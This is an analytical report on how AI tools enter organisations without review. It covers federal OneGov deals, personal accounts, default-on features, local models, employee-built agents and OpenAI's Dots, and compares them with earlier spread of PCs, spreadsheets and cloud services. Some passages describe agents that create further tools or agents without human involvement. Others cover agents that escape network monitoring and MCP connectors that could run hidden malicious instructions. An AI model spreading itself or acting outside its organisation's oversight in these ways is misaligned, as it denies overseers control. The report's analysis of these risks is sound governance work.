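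Some people inside the government disagreed with that conclusion. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a report to GSA's top officials in which an agency team found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. Largely because of safety concerns, GSA kept Grok off USAi, where federal employees try out different models. Yet it left Grok on the schedule agencies buy from, and a senior official said the agency had followed its established procedures. Reviewers had already found problems, so the dispute was about what to do with their findings.

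Central review covered only part of what an agency would want to know. A GSA official told FedScoop that data use, integration and deployment remained the agencies' responsibility. GSA could examine ChatGPT Enterprise as a product, but it would not know whether a particular office planned to use it to draft press releases or to assess benefit claims. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, argued that a contract needs a statement of work for the specific job, because agencies use the same product for different things.

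The nominal price removed one kind of scrutiny. Laura Stanton of GSA explained that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". A lengthy acquisition is partly a burden, but it is also when buyers compare competing products and ask what leaving will cost. Horton feared that agencies would build their work around a $1 product and be unable to leave when the price rose. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it bought the licence at full price. Both points can be true, but Murphy's reply doesn't address the cost of leaving a product.

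A low price also did not guarantee that anyone would use the product. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined more than 400 entries in the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses that named a supplier. Only three involved Grok, while 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft Copilot. The comparison is rough because many entries left the supplier blank, the inventory excludes the Pentagon, and Grok's 42-cent offer began only in late September. But the gap is very large, and a Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff there preferred competitors' tools. Reuters had also reported that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency told homeland security officials to use Grok before their department had approved it. That attempt to bypass review came from political pressure and had little to do with price.

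OneGov is good evidence that review can continue even when the price is near zero. A separate rule about federal information applied, and a central buyer had staff to carry out the checks. It is much weaker evidence about an employee with a free personal account, who has no central buyer and may tell nobody. Few organisations have anything like FedRAMP, either.

The cheapest offers were temporary. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). In August, a month before three of the most popular deals were due to expire, the same official said that prices would "eventually increase". GSA then agreed a 27-month deal with OpenAI, which it expected to start on October 1, 2026. Under it, agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal token price,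 with no platform fee and no minimum order. Each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. An agency can therefore start with a very small purchase, but heavy use by its staff will increase the cost to its own budget.

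## AI that arrives without a purchase

Employees can start using AI without ordering anything. They can open a personal account, use a feature that a supplier has added to existing software, run a downloaded model on a laptop, build their own tool, or link a personal agent to a work account. Purchasing staff receive no request in any of these cases, but most of them leave a record that another reviewer could find.

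### Personal accounts

An employee can open a free chatbot account in a minute or two with a personal email address. A paid plan goes on the employee's own bank card, and finance staff will see the charge only if the employee claims the money back. Free public tools are more common at work than tools provided by employers, according to a 2025 survey that Canale and Soulis cite.

The use of a personal account shows up mainly in the company's network logs. If an employee opens a chatbot in a browser on the office network, security staff can see a connection to the chatbot's address, but they see nothing if the employee uses a phone on a mobile connection.

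When employees use personal accounts, their company usually cannot read the conversations, because only the employee and the provider have the history. With ChatGPT Enterprise, a company can retrieve logs of employees' messages, even from chats they have locked with a PIN, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

Employers discover some personal accounts when they buy the same product. If a company has verified its web domain with OpenAI, some employees must move or close their personal ChatGPT workspace before they can use the company's. Since October 2026 they have had seven days to do this, and they can export their old conversations first. IT staff may therefore learn about an account after years of use, and the employee may keep a copy of the work in it. They would probably not discover an account under a private email address.

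### Features added to existing software

Reviewers assess a product as it is on the day they look at it, but suppliers of online software keep changing it. OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu on 16 dates between September 9 and October 26, 2026, or about once every three days. A firm whose reviews took as long as GitLab's could not examine every change fully.

Some changes take effect unless the customer objects. On September 17, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that drafts and edits documents inside Microsoft Word, and planned to turn on access by default from October 1. The customer's Microsoft administrators still had to allow the add-in, so one technical check remained. OpenAI charges for this feature by the token, so a company could take on a new cost without anyone making a purchase request.

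OpenAI left other decisions to the customer. Administrators had to enable the GPT-6.1 Sol model before staff could use it, and employees needed separate permission to publish websites built in ChatGPT to the public. Defaults also differ between plans. On ChatGPT Business, apps and plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. An administrator has to turn off any that the company doesn't want.

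A free introductory period can delay the financial check. In May 2026 OpenAI made workspace agents generally available to business customers. These agents can carry out whole workflows, and staff can share them with colleagues. OpenAI extended their free period to July 6, with charges to follow. Teams could have been relying on the agents for weeks before the finance department had a bill to question.

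This route leaves good records, including release notes, settings and activity logs. The product's administrator is the person most likely to notice a new feature, but may treat it as one more setting to configure and not think to tell the privacy or legal staff who approved the original product.

Software that contained no AI when the firm bought it can change in the same way. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ofer Klein, chief executive of the AI security company Reco, who warns that agents inside applications can work through "existing permissions, OAuth grants and workflow access". OAuth is a standard that lets one application use another without the user's password. Klein's company sells protection against this risk, but his point is sound. If an application already has access to customer records, an agent added to it may not need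 new permission, so neither a purchase nor a new connection prompts a review.

### Models that run on a laptop

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let an employee download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. After that, each question costs only electricity. Canale and Soulis point out that these programs create no outside network traffic when they answer, because the model runs on the user's computer.

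Network staff might notice the download, which can be several gigabytes, but they will not see anyone using the model afterwards. Staff who manage the company's laptops are more likely to detect it, because the programs leave files, model folders and open ports that an inventory tool can look for. Running the model inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the laptop, hides much of this evidence.

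Local models avoid one of the main risks that reviewers look for, because no supplier receives the data. The answers may still be wrong, and an agent can use a local model to decide which commands to run. Adoption by this route depends on companies releasing good models small enough for a laptop. Falling token prices contribute little, and adoption would continue even if API prices rose sharply.

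### Tools that employees build

A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python that send text to a model, read the reply and run the commands in it. Such a script has no installer or product name, so a software inventory of the laptop it runs on would list only Python. The script may also finish within seconds, before a periodic scan can catch it.

Network logs may not help much either, because a script can reach a model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models from many providers, or through a relay with an unrelated web address.

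The script still needs an account. According to *AI Trust OS*, developers reach models through personal or team API keys (codes that identify the account), and experiments built this way sometimes become part of a live product without a security review. Usage is billed to the account, so whoever manages a team's budget could notice an unfamiliar charge, but the total alone would reveal little about what the script does or which data it uses.

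*AI Trust OS* proposes using a more detailed record, the traces of model requests that many engineering teams already store in their monitoring software. Each trace includes which program made the request and how many tokens it used. Compliance staff could compile an inventory from these traces without waiting for developers to fill in forms. But the inventory would include only tools connected to the monitoring software, and developers are unlikely to connect a quick script.

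Employees can also build tools without writing code. Members of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can make private websites, such as a dashboard of unresolved issues, that draw on the company's other applications. OpenAI requires the organisation's approval for this, and administrators must allow each type of connection. A tool built inside an approved product can therefore leave a much better record than a script on a laptop.

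Building a tool can replace a purchase that would have led to a review. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their employer had turned down a software product because staff could make one themselves with AI coding agents, according to a trade press report that Canale and Soulis cite. These decisions were probably not secret, and IT staff may have taken part in many of them. But much of an ordinary software review concerns the supplier. When a firm builds the tool itself, there is no supplier to provide an audit report or sign a contract, so someone at the firm has to examine the code.

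The evidence on how much AI speeds up programming is mixed. An early experiment found a 55.8% speed-up on a well-defined task, while a randomised trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well. That trial used early-2025 tools, which are now badly out of date. Canale and Soulis also argue that expert speed matters less here than whether an employee can make a small tool good enough for their own use. This seems right, since most office workers would never have written such a tool by hand.

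### Personal agents linked to work accounts

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot runs around the clock on its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. The user can contact it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Meta's Muse as a popular rival.

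If an employee with a personal subscription connects a dot to their work mailbox, the dot needs permission to read the mail. The staff who manage the company's accounts can look up that permission or stop employees from granting it. The same should be true of Muse. A connected agent is therefore easier to find than a chatbot that employees paste text into, provided that someone checks the list of permissions.

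An agent is harder to notice when it signs in with an employee's password. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites using ChatGPT's password manager. If an employee stores a work password there, the company's log may show only that the employee signed in, perhaps from an unfamiliar location. A code sent to the employee's phone might stop the agent, unless the employee passes the code on.

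Searching the employee's laptop for the agent would not help much, because the agent runs on OpenAI's computers. Email could also travel from the company's cloud mailbox to the agent without crossing the office network. Data loss prevention software that watches only laptops and office network traffic would miss that transfer.

Companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise get Dots by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, explains that the default took effect on November 18, 2026, letting any member of an eligible workspace create a dot unless an administrator had opted out. OpenAI had planned to start charging that day but postponed billing to January 14, 2027, and had not published its rates by November 19.

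Employees can therefore use these dots for eight weeks before finance staff receive a bill. Only work that a dot hands over to certain other ChatGPT services costs money immediately. Digital Matters advises administrators to use the time to find out who has a dot and decide who should keep one. That review would be useful, but it would happen after staff had started using the tool.

Evidence about personal agents at work is still scarce. The Australian managers who reported no unapproved agents gave their interviews before Dots existed.

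### The timing objection

ChatGPT has been free since November 2022, before most of the fall in AI prices. This is a serious problem for the claim that falling prices undermined review, because unapproved use seems to have come first. Canale and Soulis cite the case of Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in May 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions did not fall until November 2023, when the first cheaper model arrived.

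One reply is that cheaper inference still matters indirectly, because it helps vendors afford better free plans and new features on existing plans. In 2023 a free chatbot could answer questions about text that an employee pasted into it. An agent that monitors a mailbox all day needs far more computing power, so vendors can offer it to ordinary users only once it is cheap enough to run.

The history of Dots supports this reply. OpenAI at first limited them to its $100-a-month Pro plan, partly because Dots needed so much computing power, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz. In early November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said that a wider release would require a breakthrough in efficiency.

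That month OpenAI began sending some of the dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, its best model. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. On December 2 it added Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan at no extra charge, which a member of its technical staff attributed to its models' improved efficiency, Forlini reports.

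The annual cost of access to a dot for an employee who pays personally fell from $1,200 to $240 in about nine weeks. Few people would spend $1,200 of their own money on a tool for work, but many could afford $240. A price cut like this seems to let employees stop asking for approval.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI often launches features on its expensive plans and extends them later, as it did with its Codex coding tool in 2025. It also wants to compete with Muse, and it may be offering Dots at a loss. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. If investors' money is paying for cheap access, OpenAI may have to restrict that access when funding runs short, even if its models keep getting more efficient. But the $45 billion covers far more than Dots, so it is weak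 evidence that Dots loses money.

The evidence also concerns a paid plan. OpenAI could fund free accounts through subscriptions, advertising or investment, and the release of Dots to Plus subscribers does not show how much each source contributes.

Business customers' experience fits the reply less well. OpenAI charges them by the token for ChatGPT in Word and plans to charge for Enterprise dots from January. Cheaper inference may have helped OpenAI offer these features, but it hasn't made them free, and finance staff could eventually become involved again because of the bills.

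The timing objection defeats the claim that falling prices started unapproved use. Falling prices may still have spread unapproved use to more powerful tools, though that claim currently relies heavily on one company's explanation of one product.

### When tools make more tools

An agent acts with the privileges of the person who runs it, so it can install software, write scripts and schedule them to run without asking the IT department. It may also create other agents. Canale and Soulis (November 2026) derive the condition for runaway growth given earlier, σφ > δ, from a simple model.

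The model begins with ordinary shadow IT, the tools employees use without approval. Each participating employee adds κ such tools a month, and each month a share δ of the total disappears because IT staff remove them or users abandon them. Once all N employees take part, the number of tools settles at κN/δ, where monthly additions equal losses.

With agents, the number of unapproved tools next month is

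X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

where:

- X(t) is the number of unapproved tools in month t, including scripts and automations
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent
- ρ is the number of tools that each of those employees creates a month
- δ is the share of tools that disappear each month
- φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents
- σ is the number of new tools that each of those agents creates a month without human involvement.

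To find the condition for runaway growth, write g for 1 − δ + σφ and suppose that every employee uses an agent, so that A(t) stays at N. If the number of tools settles at some level X*, next month's number must equal this month's:

X* = gX* + ρN, so X* = ρN / (1 − g) = ρN / (δ − σφ).

X* is positive only if δ is greater than σφ. In that case g is less than 1, and the stock approaches a ceiling of X* as the distance between them shrinks each month. If σφ is greater than δ, then g is greater than 1 and the stock grows exponentially, because agents create tools faster than the organisation loses them. If σφ equals δ, the stock grows by ρN every month.

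Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5, which means each agent user creates one tool every two months. Their results imply σφ = 0.10. If 5% of tools disappear each month, g is 1.05, and the stock grows by 5% a month on top of what employees create. If 15% disappear, g is 0.95, and the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee.

The table shows how the number of tools per employee would change with these values, starting from no tools and with everyone using an agent from the first month. In the original illustration, adoption rises gradually to about 70% of employees after a year.

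| Time | 5% disappear each month | 10% disappear each month | 15% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 years | 177 | 30.0 | 9.5 |

The numbers are enormously different after five years, but after one year they are close enough that an organisation with an incomplete count would struggle to tell which path it was on.

An organisation can stay below the threshold and still have many unapproved tools. In the same illustration, a ceiling of 10 tools per employee is ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT. To reach the ordinary level only by removing tools, the organisation would have to remove 60% of its unapproved ones every month.

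Changing the other quantities may be easier. Approved alternatives reduce the number of people who use unapproved agents, and limits on what agents may install reduce ρ and σ. If 15% of tools disappear each month, halving either ρ or σφ would lower the ceiling from 10 to 5. The organisation needs to find tools before it can deliberately remove them, so the same paper tests a program that detects agents on Windows laptops.

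These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Canale and Soulis also stress that growth is exponential because the model is linear, meaning that twice as many tools always produce twice as many new ones. In practice, employees' attention and useful tasks are limited, and somebody has to pay for the computing power.

Agents use tokens to create tools, so cheaper inference could raise the model's ρ and σ, while a spending cap could lower them. An agent on a flat-rate plan would also stop when it reached the plan's usage limit.

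The model counts every tool equally, which may exaggerate the problem. A script that renames files matters much less than an agent that reads a mailbox. Employees probably use many scripts once and forget about them, which would make δ high without any work by IT staff. However, a forgotten script can still do harm if it contains a password or continues to run on a schedule.

### Counts from developers' machines

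The security company Snyk found in *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, a connector that gives an agent access to a tool or a source of data. It might let the agent control a browser or read the files on a laptop. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Snyk also found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 37% ran three or more.

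Some of the connectors were unsafe. Among developers with a connector, one in seven had at least one security problem in their setup, and one in 12 had a problem that Snyk rated high or critical. According to Muncaster, Reco examined 500 MCP servers and found that half could run commands directly on the computer. An agent using such a server could do real damage if it followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or document.

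Canale and Soulis cite the 50.8% figure as evidence that agents are spreading, but Snyk counted connectors whether or not the employer had approved them, so the figure does not show how many were unapproved. Snyk warned that developers may install connectors outside the company's central inventory, but did not measure how often this happens. Some of the data came from early adopters of Snyk's security product, who may not be typical.

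Developers also use connectors much more than other employees do. In a study of about 177,000 agent tools that Canale and Soulis cite, software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads. Snyk's count therefore suggests that many developers are extending their agents, but not that accountants or lawyers are. It can't be used to estimate σ, because people could have installed all of these connectors themselves.

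Snyk (2026) also reported that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. This figure describes security teams that list their AI models but leave out related components, such as connectors and databases. Canale and Soulis use it to argue that most unapproved tools go unfound, but a company could have approved all of these components and still have an incomplete list.

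Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) points out that the report's data cover only Snyk users who had completed a particular scan. Of 3,044 accounts, 33% showed signs of an agent framework, an MCP server or both, up from 28.4% in the first edition. The first edition covered only about 500 environments, so part of the increase may reflect a different mix of customers.

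Reco's estimate is closer to what the model needs. Muncaster reports that Reco estimated 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and medium-sized businesses, or about 0.4 per employee. That is far below the ceiling of 10 in Canale and Soulis's illustration, although Reco may have missed many scripts that employees wrote themselves.

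## Earlier cases: personal computers, spreadsheets and cloud services

Long before AI, personal computers, spreadsheets and cloud services each became cheap enough for employees to adopt without approval. Enough time has passed to see how much review organisations later restored.

### Personal computers as "electronic typewriters"

In 1980 a large company's computers usually belonged to its data processing department, the forerunner of today's IT department. Data processing managers wanted to control all computing in the company, but Business Week's *Discovering a vast potential market* (1980) described how other managers were buying personal computers without going through them. Mainframes and minicomputers, the larger machines that many people shared, needed approval from executives. Personal computers were cheap enough to buy without it, and managers could hide the cost in a departmental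 budget. Many also listed the machines on purchase orders as "electronic typewriters" or "office equipment" to avoid a confrontation with data processing.

Other computers came in from home. Robert Wickham, a market researcher, told the magazine that professionals justified buying a computer for home or hobby use, then found it most useful for their jobs and took it to work. He estimated that a third of the 750,000 personal computers shipped by then had ended up in private offices.

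One middle manager at a West Coast film studio wanted a program to track his department's work in progress after the department suddenly doubled in size. He asked data processing staff to write one, but after waiting six months he gave up and spent $2,500 of his own money on an Apple computer and software. He admitted that his system was less sophisticated than what data processing would have built, "but it works". He then bought two more Apples with company money.

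He would have to spend about $10,100 today. The American consumer price index rose from 83.3 in August 1980, when he bought the computer (US Inflation Calculator, *Consumer Price Index and Annual Percent Changes from 1913 to 2008*), to 337.5 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). Professionals were typically buying $5,000 models, which would cost nearly $20,000 today, more than an American federal employee can now spend as a micro-purchase.

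Personal computers were therefore cheap only compared with the machines companies were used to approving. This fits the spending-limit model, in which only the price relative to the limit matters.

Central computing staff did take part in the purchase of a larger machine at about the same time. EDP Analyzer's *Some Users Want Their Own Computers* (1982), an issue of a newsletter for computing managers, describes how the vehicle maintenance department of Mountain Bell, a telephone company, bought a $54,000 minicomputer system (about $200,000 today) in 1981. The department ran the project itself, but an analyst from the central computing department helped write the requirements, and central staff handled the hardware contract. The department would have found it very hard to pass off such a large purchase as a typewriter. This is only one example, though, and a bigger system needs more technical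 help whatever it costs.

The film-studio manager wanted his own computer because the official service was slow, and he could get one because it cost $2,500. EDP Analyzer likewise lists falling prices, easier software and dissatisfaction with data processing as the reasons people most often gave for wanting their own machines, and adds that the public was becoming more familiar with computers.

A few years later, Bair's essay *Personal Computers and the Office of the Future*, in the National Academies volume *Managing Microcomputers*, put the number of personal computers in businesses at about 900,000. Data processing departments had installed 150,000, and the other 750,000, or five in six, were under individual control.

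Bair managed advanced systems at Hewlett-Packard, which sold personal computers, and his essay gives no source for the count. Department heads may also have reviewed and approved many of the 750,000 in the ordinary way. But if the count is even roughly right, the staff who knew most about computers had no part in most of the purchases.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets were one of the main reasons to buy these computers. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, had sold well over 25,000 copies by December 1980, and analysts told Business Week that it might account for 20,000 Apple computer sales. Once an employee has such a program, making another spreadsheet costs nothing, like asking a free chatbot another question, so no purchase prompts anyone to check the formulas.

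Spreadsheet formulas are often wrong. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) reproduces spreadsheet-error researcher Raymond Panko's 1998 summary of seven audits. The auditors, who typically came from outside the organisation, found errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets in real use. They also counted the faulty cells in 43 of these spreadsheets, which averaged 5.2% of the cells containing formulas.

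A small error rate per cell is enough to produce a very high rate per spreadsheet. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, gives the calculation. If a share p of a spreadsheet's distinct formulas are wrong and it has n of them, the chance that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Someone with a 1% chance of getting each formula wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a spreadsheet with 100 distinct formulas, and a 95% chance in one with 300.

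This calculation treats each formula as a separate chance for error, but copying a formula also copies any mistake in it. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports an audit of 78 spreadsheets that found 109 kinds of error in 1,832 places, or about 17 places for each kind. The errors affected 3.03% of non-empty cells.

Pryor warns that such figures are hard to interpret. Auditors disagree about what counts as a significant error, and they may choose spreadsheets that already look suspicious, or especially useful ones that colleagues have probably examined more closely. The results also depend heavily on method. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists another seven audits, which found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used techniques likely to miss errors. The most recent ones, which generally used better methods, found errors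 in at least 86%.

Most spreadsheet errors are not disastrous. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two experienced spreadsheet auditors independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. At that rate, a company with 1,000 spreadsheets would have about 50 with such errors, and it would not know which ones without an audit.

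Lack of training does not fully explain these errors. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) notes that the employees who design spreadsheets usually have no formal training, but it also cites an experiment in which 38% of participants with a background in information systems made errors when calculating the cost of building a wall, a simple task. *Sarbanes-Oxley* argues that everyone has a similar minimum error rate and that working more carefully reduces it only modestly.

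If that is right, an unreviewed spreadsheet mainly lacks a second person to check it. The audits can't show how much difference that person would make, because they don't compare reviewed and unreviewed spreadsheets.

### The JPMorgan loss

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. The bank's chief investment office, which held the position, tracked its risk using value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio might lose over a short period in all but the worst cases.

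That estimate came from a new model that ran on spreadsheets. According to the bank's 129-page report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, staff had to fill in a series of Excel files by copying and pasting data from one to another. One formula contained an error that lowered the value at risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), so the position looked safer than it was.

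The bank had reviewed the model, so this was not shadow IT. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the bank's Model Review Group calling the manual process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The trade publication CFO reports that a risk committee still approved the model, and that the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations.

In January 2012 the trader who supervised the model's author told him in an email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's report found some evidence that this pressure made the review group move faster.

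The spreadsheet only partly explains the loss. The trades themselves lost the money, and the report also criticised how the office was run. For example, its risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The remedies in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the American securities regulator, cover far more than spreadsheets, including better governance of models. A board committee also recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approval.

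The case is therefore weak evidence about tools that skip review, but better evidence that review can fail when the people who want a tool can pressure the people who check it. Speeding up the approval of AI is likewise useful only if reviewers can still reject a tool.

### Requests, bulk contracts and information centres

By June 1982 companies were trying to regain some control over end-user computing, in which staff outside the data processing department ran their own computers and programs. EDP Analyzer reported that several data processing departments had written formal policies for buying small machines. These policies usually required an employee to submit a request that described the intended use and estimated the benefits and savings.

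In return, these departments handled requests as quickly as possible and helped with buying and maintaining the machine. This makes asking for approval more attractive in the employee's choice described earlier, because the wait is shorter and people who go around the process don't get that help.

Some data processing departments also became the central buyer, to negotiate better prices and maintenance contracts. Business Week had already quoted a manufacturer who expected companies to sign annual agreements for computers, as they did for copiers and typewriters. In the public sector, the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium negotiated a statewide contract with Apple in 1978, and by 1982 secondary schools had used it to buy more than 2,300 computers at a discount.

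Bulk buying made computer purchases large enough again for senior staff to examine. *From PC's to Managerial Workstations* (Laudon, 1985) mentions that one of the world's largest brokerage firms had ordered more than 20,000 machines at about $5,000 each. That order came to about $100 million, too much to hide in a departmental budget the way a manager could hide a single computer.

Central buyers, however, had trouble keeping up with the technology. Companies were still recommending 8-bit computers as their standard when more powerful 16-bit models were arriving. EDP Analyzer called it short-sighted to standardise on particular hardware, because a machine that looked adequate could seem obsolete to its user six months later. It recommended standardising on operating systems, programming languages and communication standards instead. Companies that approve one AI model face a similar problem.

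Some companies tried to restrict purchases, but one offered employees interest-free loans to buy any personal computer they liked, so that they would become familiar with computers. Even if the machines were meant for home use, the newsletter predicted that some would show up at work.

Other companies concentrated on support. IBM promoted the information centre, a small group of specialists who gave employees tools, training and advice so that they could do their own computing. At IBM Canada, 11 staff supported more than 800 users. American Can set up a similar "micro center" for personal computers, starting with one Apple, VisiCalc and a graphics program. Two employees gave 90-minute demonstrations, and were swamped with interested colleagues after an announcement in the company newspaper.

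Most employees who tried a program on their own problem at the micro centre then bought a computer rather than book more time there. The centre failed to limit the number of personal computers, but it put IT staff in touch with employees before they bought anything, which few other controls did.

Companies also restricted what employees could do with central data from a personal computer. All the companies EDP Analyzer had heard about let employees copy data from company systems but not enter or change it. This rule applied to the connection with those systems, so it worked the same way whatever the computer cost.

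It was harder to control what employees did with the copied data. They could keep sensitive files on a floppy disk locked in a drawer, which in some ways was safer than a shared system. But a data administrator probably couldn't know whether someone was compiling personal data illegally. The newsletter suggested explaining the rules to employees and perhaps doing surprise audits.

Approving a machine also did not mean approving everything people later did with it. EDP Analyzer observed that when departments installed a shared computer, many applications suddenly appeared that nobody had mentioned when justifying the purchase. A firm that approves an AI product for one task can likewise expect people to use it for others.

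### How well the controls worked

The early results were poor. Laudon cites a survey in which the trade magazine *Datamation* questioned data processing managers at 2,000 organisations. Seventy percent of the managers thought they should help decide which hardware and software to buy, but only a quarter knew where all their organisation's personal computers were. More than 40% expected problems with data security and the control of sensitive information.

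Laudon's own survey covered who actually made decisions at 25 financial organisations, including 11 of the largest banks in the New York area. Individual users had the most influence. Data processing staff ranked only slightly above the answer "no one". They had some say over technical matters such as maintenance and networks, but did not make the final decisions even there.

More than half of the offices surveyed trained users, suggested or developed applications, and maintained libraries of programs or data. The least common management practices were checking data quality, checking programs and formulas, and reviewing documentation. Companies brought back support much more successfully than checking, which probably helps explain why auditors later found so many errors in spreadsheets.

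In organisations that had networked many of their personal computers, managers were much more likely to carry out specific quality controls, and data processing staff had a stronger role. Laudon tested whether this was because these organisations had owned computers for longer, but experience did not explain the difference. Four of the seven practices in the survey were more common in the less experienced organisations.

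Laudon calls the numbers exploratory, and it isn't clear whether the networks or the controls came first. Some organisations may have had good networks and strong central management before they bought any personal computers, so the network may not have caused the controls. But it plausibly contributed, because a manager who wanted data from the mainframe needed help from the people who ran it, which gave those staff a chance to ask questions.

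The purchase price also understated what the computers cost companies. A complete machine cost about $5,000, but another estimate that Laudon cites put the full cost at $26,000, including network connections, shared storage and other support. A reviewer who looked only at the purchase order would have seen less than a fifth of the full cost.

Spreadsheets needed different controls, because a company could know where every computer was without knowing what was in the files. Auditors tried to find the files that mattered most, and *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* describes software meant to help them do this without examining every file. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also gave listed American companies a legal reason to check their spreadsheets, because it requires them to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many used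 spreadsheets to prepare their accounts.

Software also reduced the work involved in each check. Auditors using a software tool on the 78 industrial spreadsheets had to examine only about one formula cell in five in detail.

There is little evidence on how many serious errors these inventories and tools have prevented. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* reports Panko's view that no "silver bullet" exists for finding errors efficiently. An inventory helps only with the files it lists. In 2012, JPMorgan had a group dedicated to reviewing models but was still calculating the risk of a very large portfolio by copy and paste.

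### Cloud computing for $6.40

Cloud services let a firm rent computing power or software over the internet. The drug company Eli Lilly, an early customer, once "effectively paid $89" to analyse drug development data that would otherwise have required it to buy 25 servers, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly uses cloud computing for clinical data analysis*. Fierce Biotech took the figure from an article by the consultancy Accenture.

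*Pharmaceuticals Test-Drive the Cloud* (Miller, 2009) quotes an even cheaper example that Dave Powers of Eli Lilly gave to a chemistry magazine. The company rented 64 machines from Amazon, finished a bioinformatics job and shut the machines down, all within 20 minutes. It paid $6.40, or 10 cents a machine. Installing and qualifying a similar cluster internally would have taken 12 weeks.

Eli Lilly's programme shows how far the cloud could reduce the size of a purchase. Somebody has to approve a capital investment in twenty-five servers, but $89 would fit on almost any expense claim. The company's own IT staff ran the programme, so it is not evidence that employees avoided review.

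The 12 weeks also included qualifying the equipment, which in the drug industry means testing it and documenting that it works as intended. A scientist who rented machines on a personal card could have avoided that step along with the delay. An official at the Food and Drug Administration, America's drug regulator, told the magazine that if clinical trial records moved to the cloud, the agency would want protection against tampering, and that responsibility for data security would probably stay with the company running the trial.

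### Cisco's counts of cloud services

The best-known figures for unapproved cloud use come from the networking company Cisco. In its first count, IT heads estimated that their organisations used 51 cloud services on average, while Cisco found about 730, the news site CIO Dive reported. In a later count, IT heads estimated 91, while Cisco's announcement, *You Can't Manage What You Can't See* (2016), gives the actual average for large enterprises as 1,220.

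| | IT heads' estimate | Services Cisco found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 51 | 730 | 14 |
| Later count | 91 | 1,220 | 13 |

IT heads raised their estimates almost exactly in line with the growth in cloud services, so they seem to have known that use was increasing but not how much they were missing. Employees at CityMD, a chain of 50 urgent care centres, used 522 cloud services, but the IT department formally supported only 15 to 20.

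Cisco had a commercial interest in a high number, because it published the later count to launch a subscription product that finds cloud services on a company's network, at roughly $1 to $2 per employee per month. Still, the count was based on observed traffic, which is better than asking people to remember. Cisco used software that tracked activity on networking and security devices it had sold to companies, according to CIO Dive.

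The gap between the two columns may overstate the number of unapproved services, because an IT head might have approved a service years earlier and forgotten it, or another department might have reviewed it. A count of services also gives equal weight to a website that one employee visited and a database that holds every customer's record.

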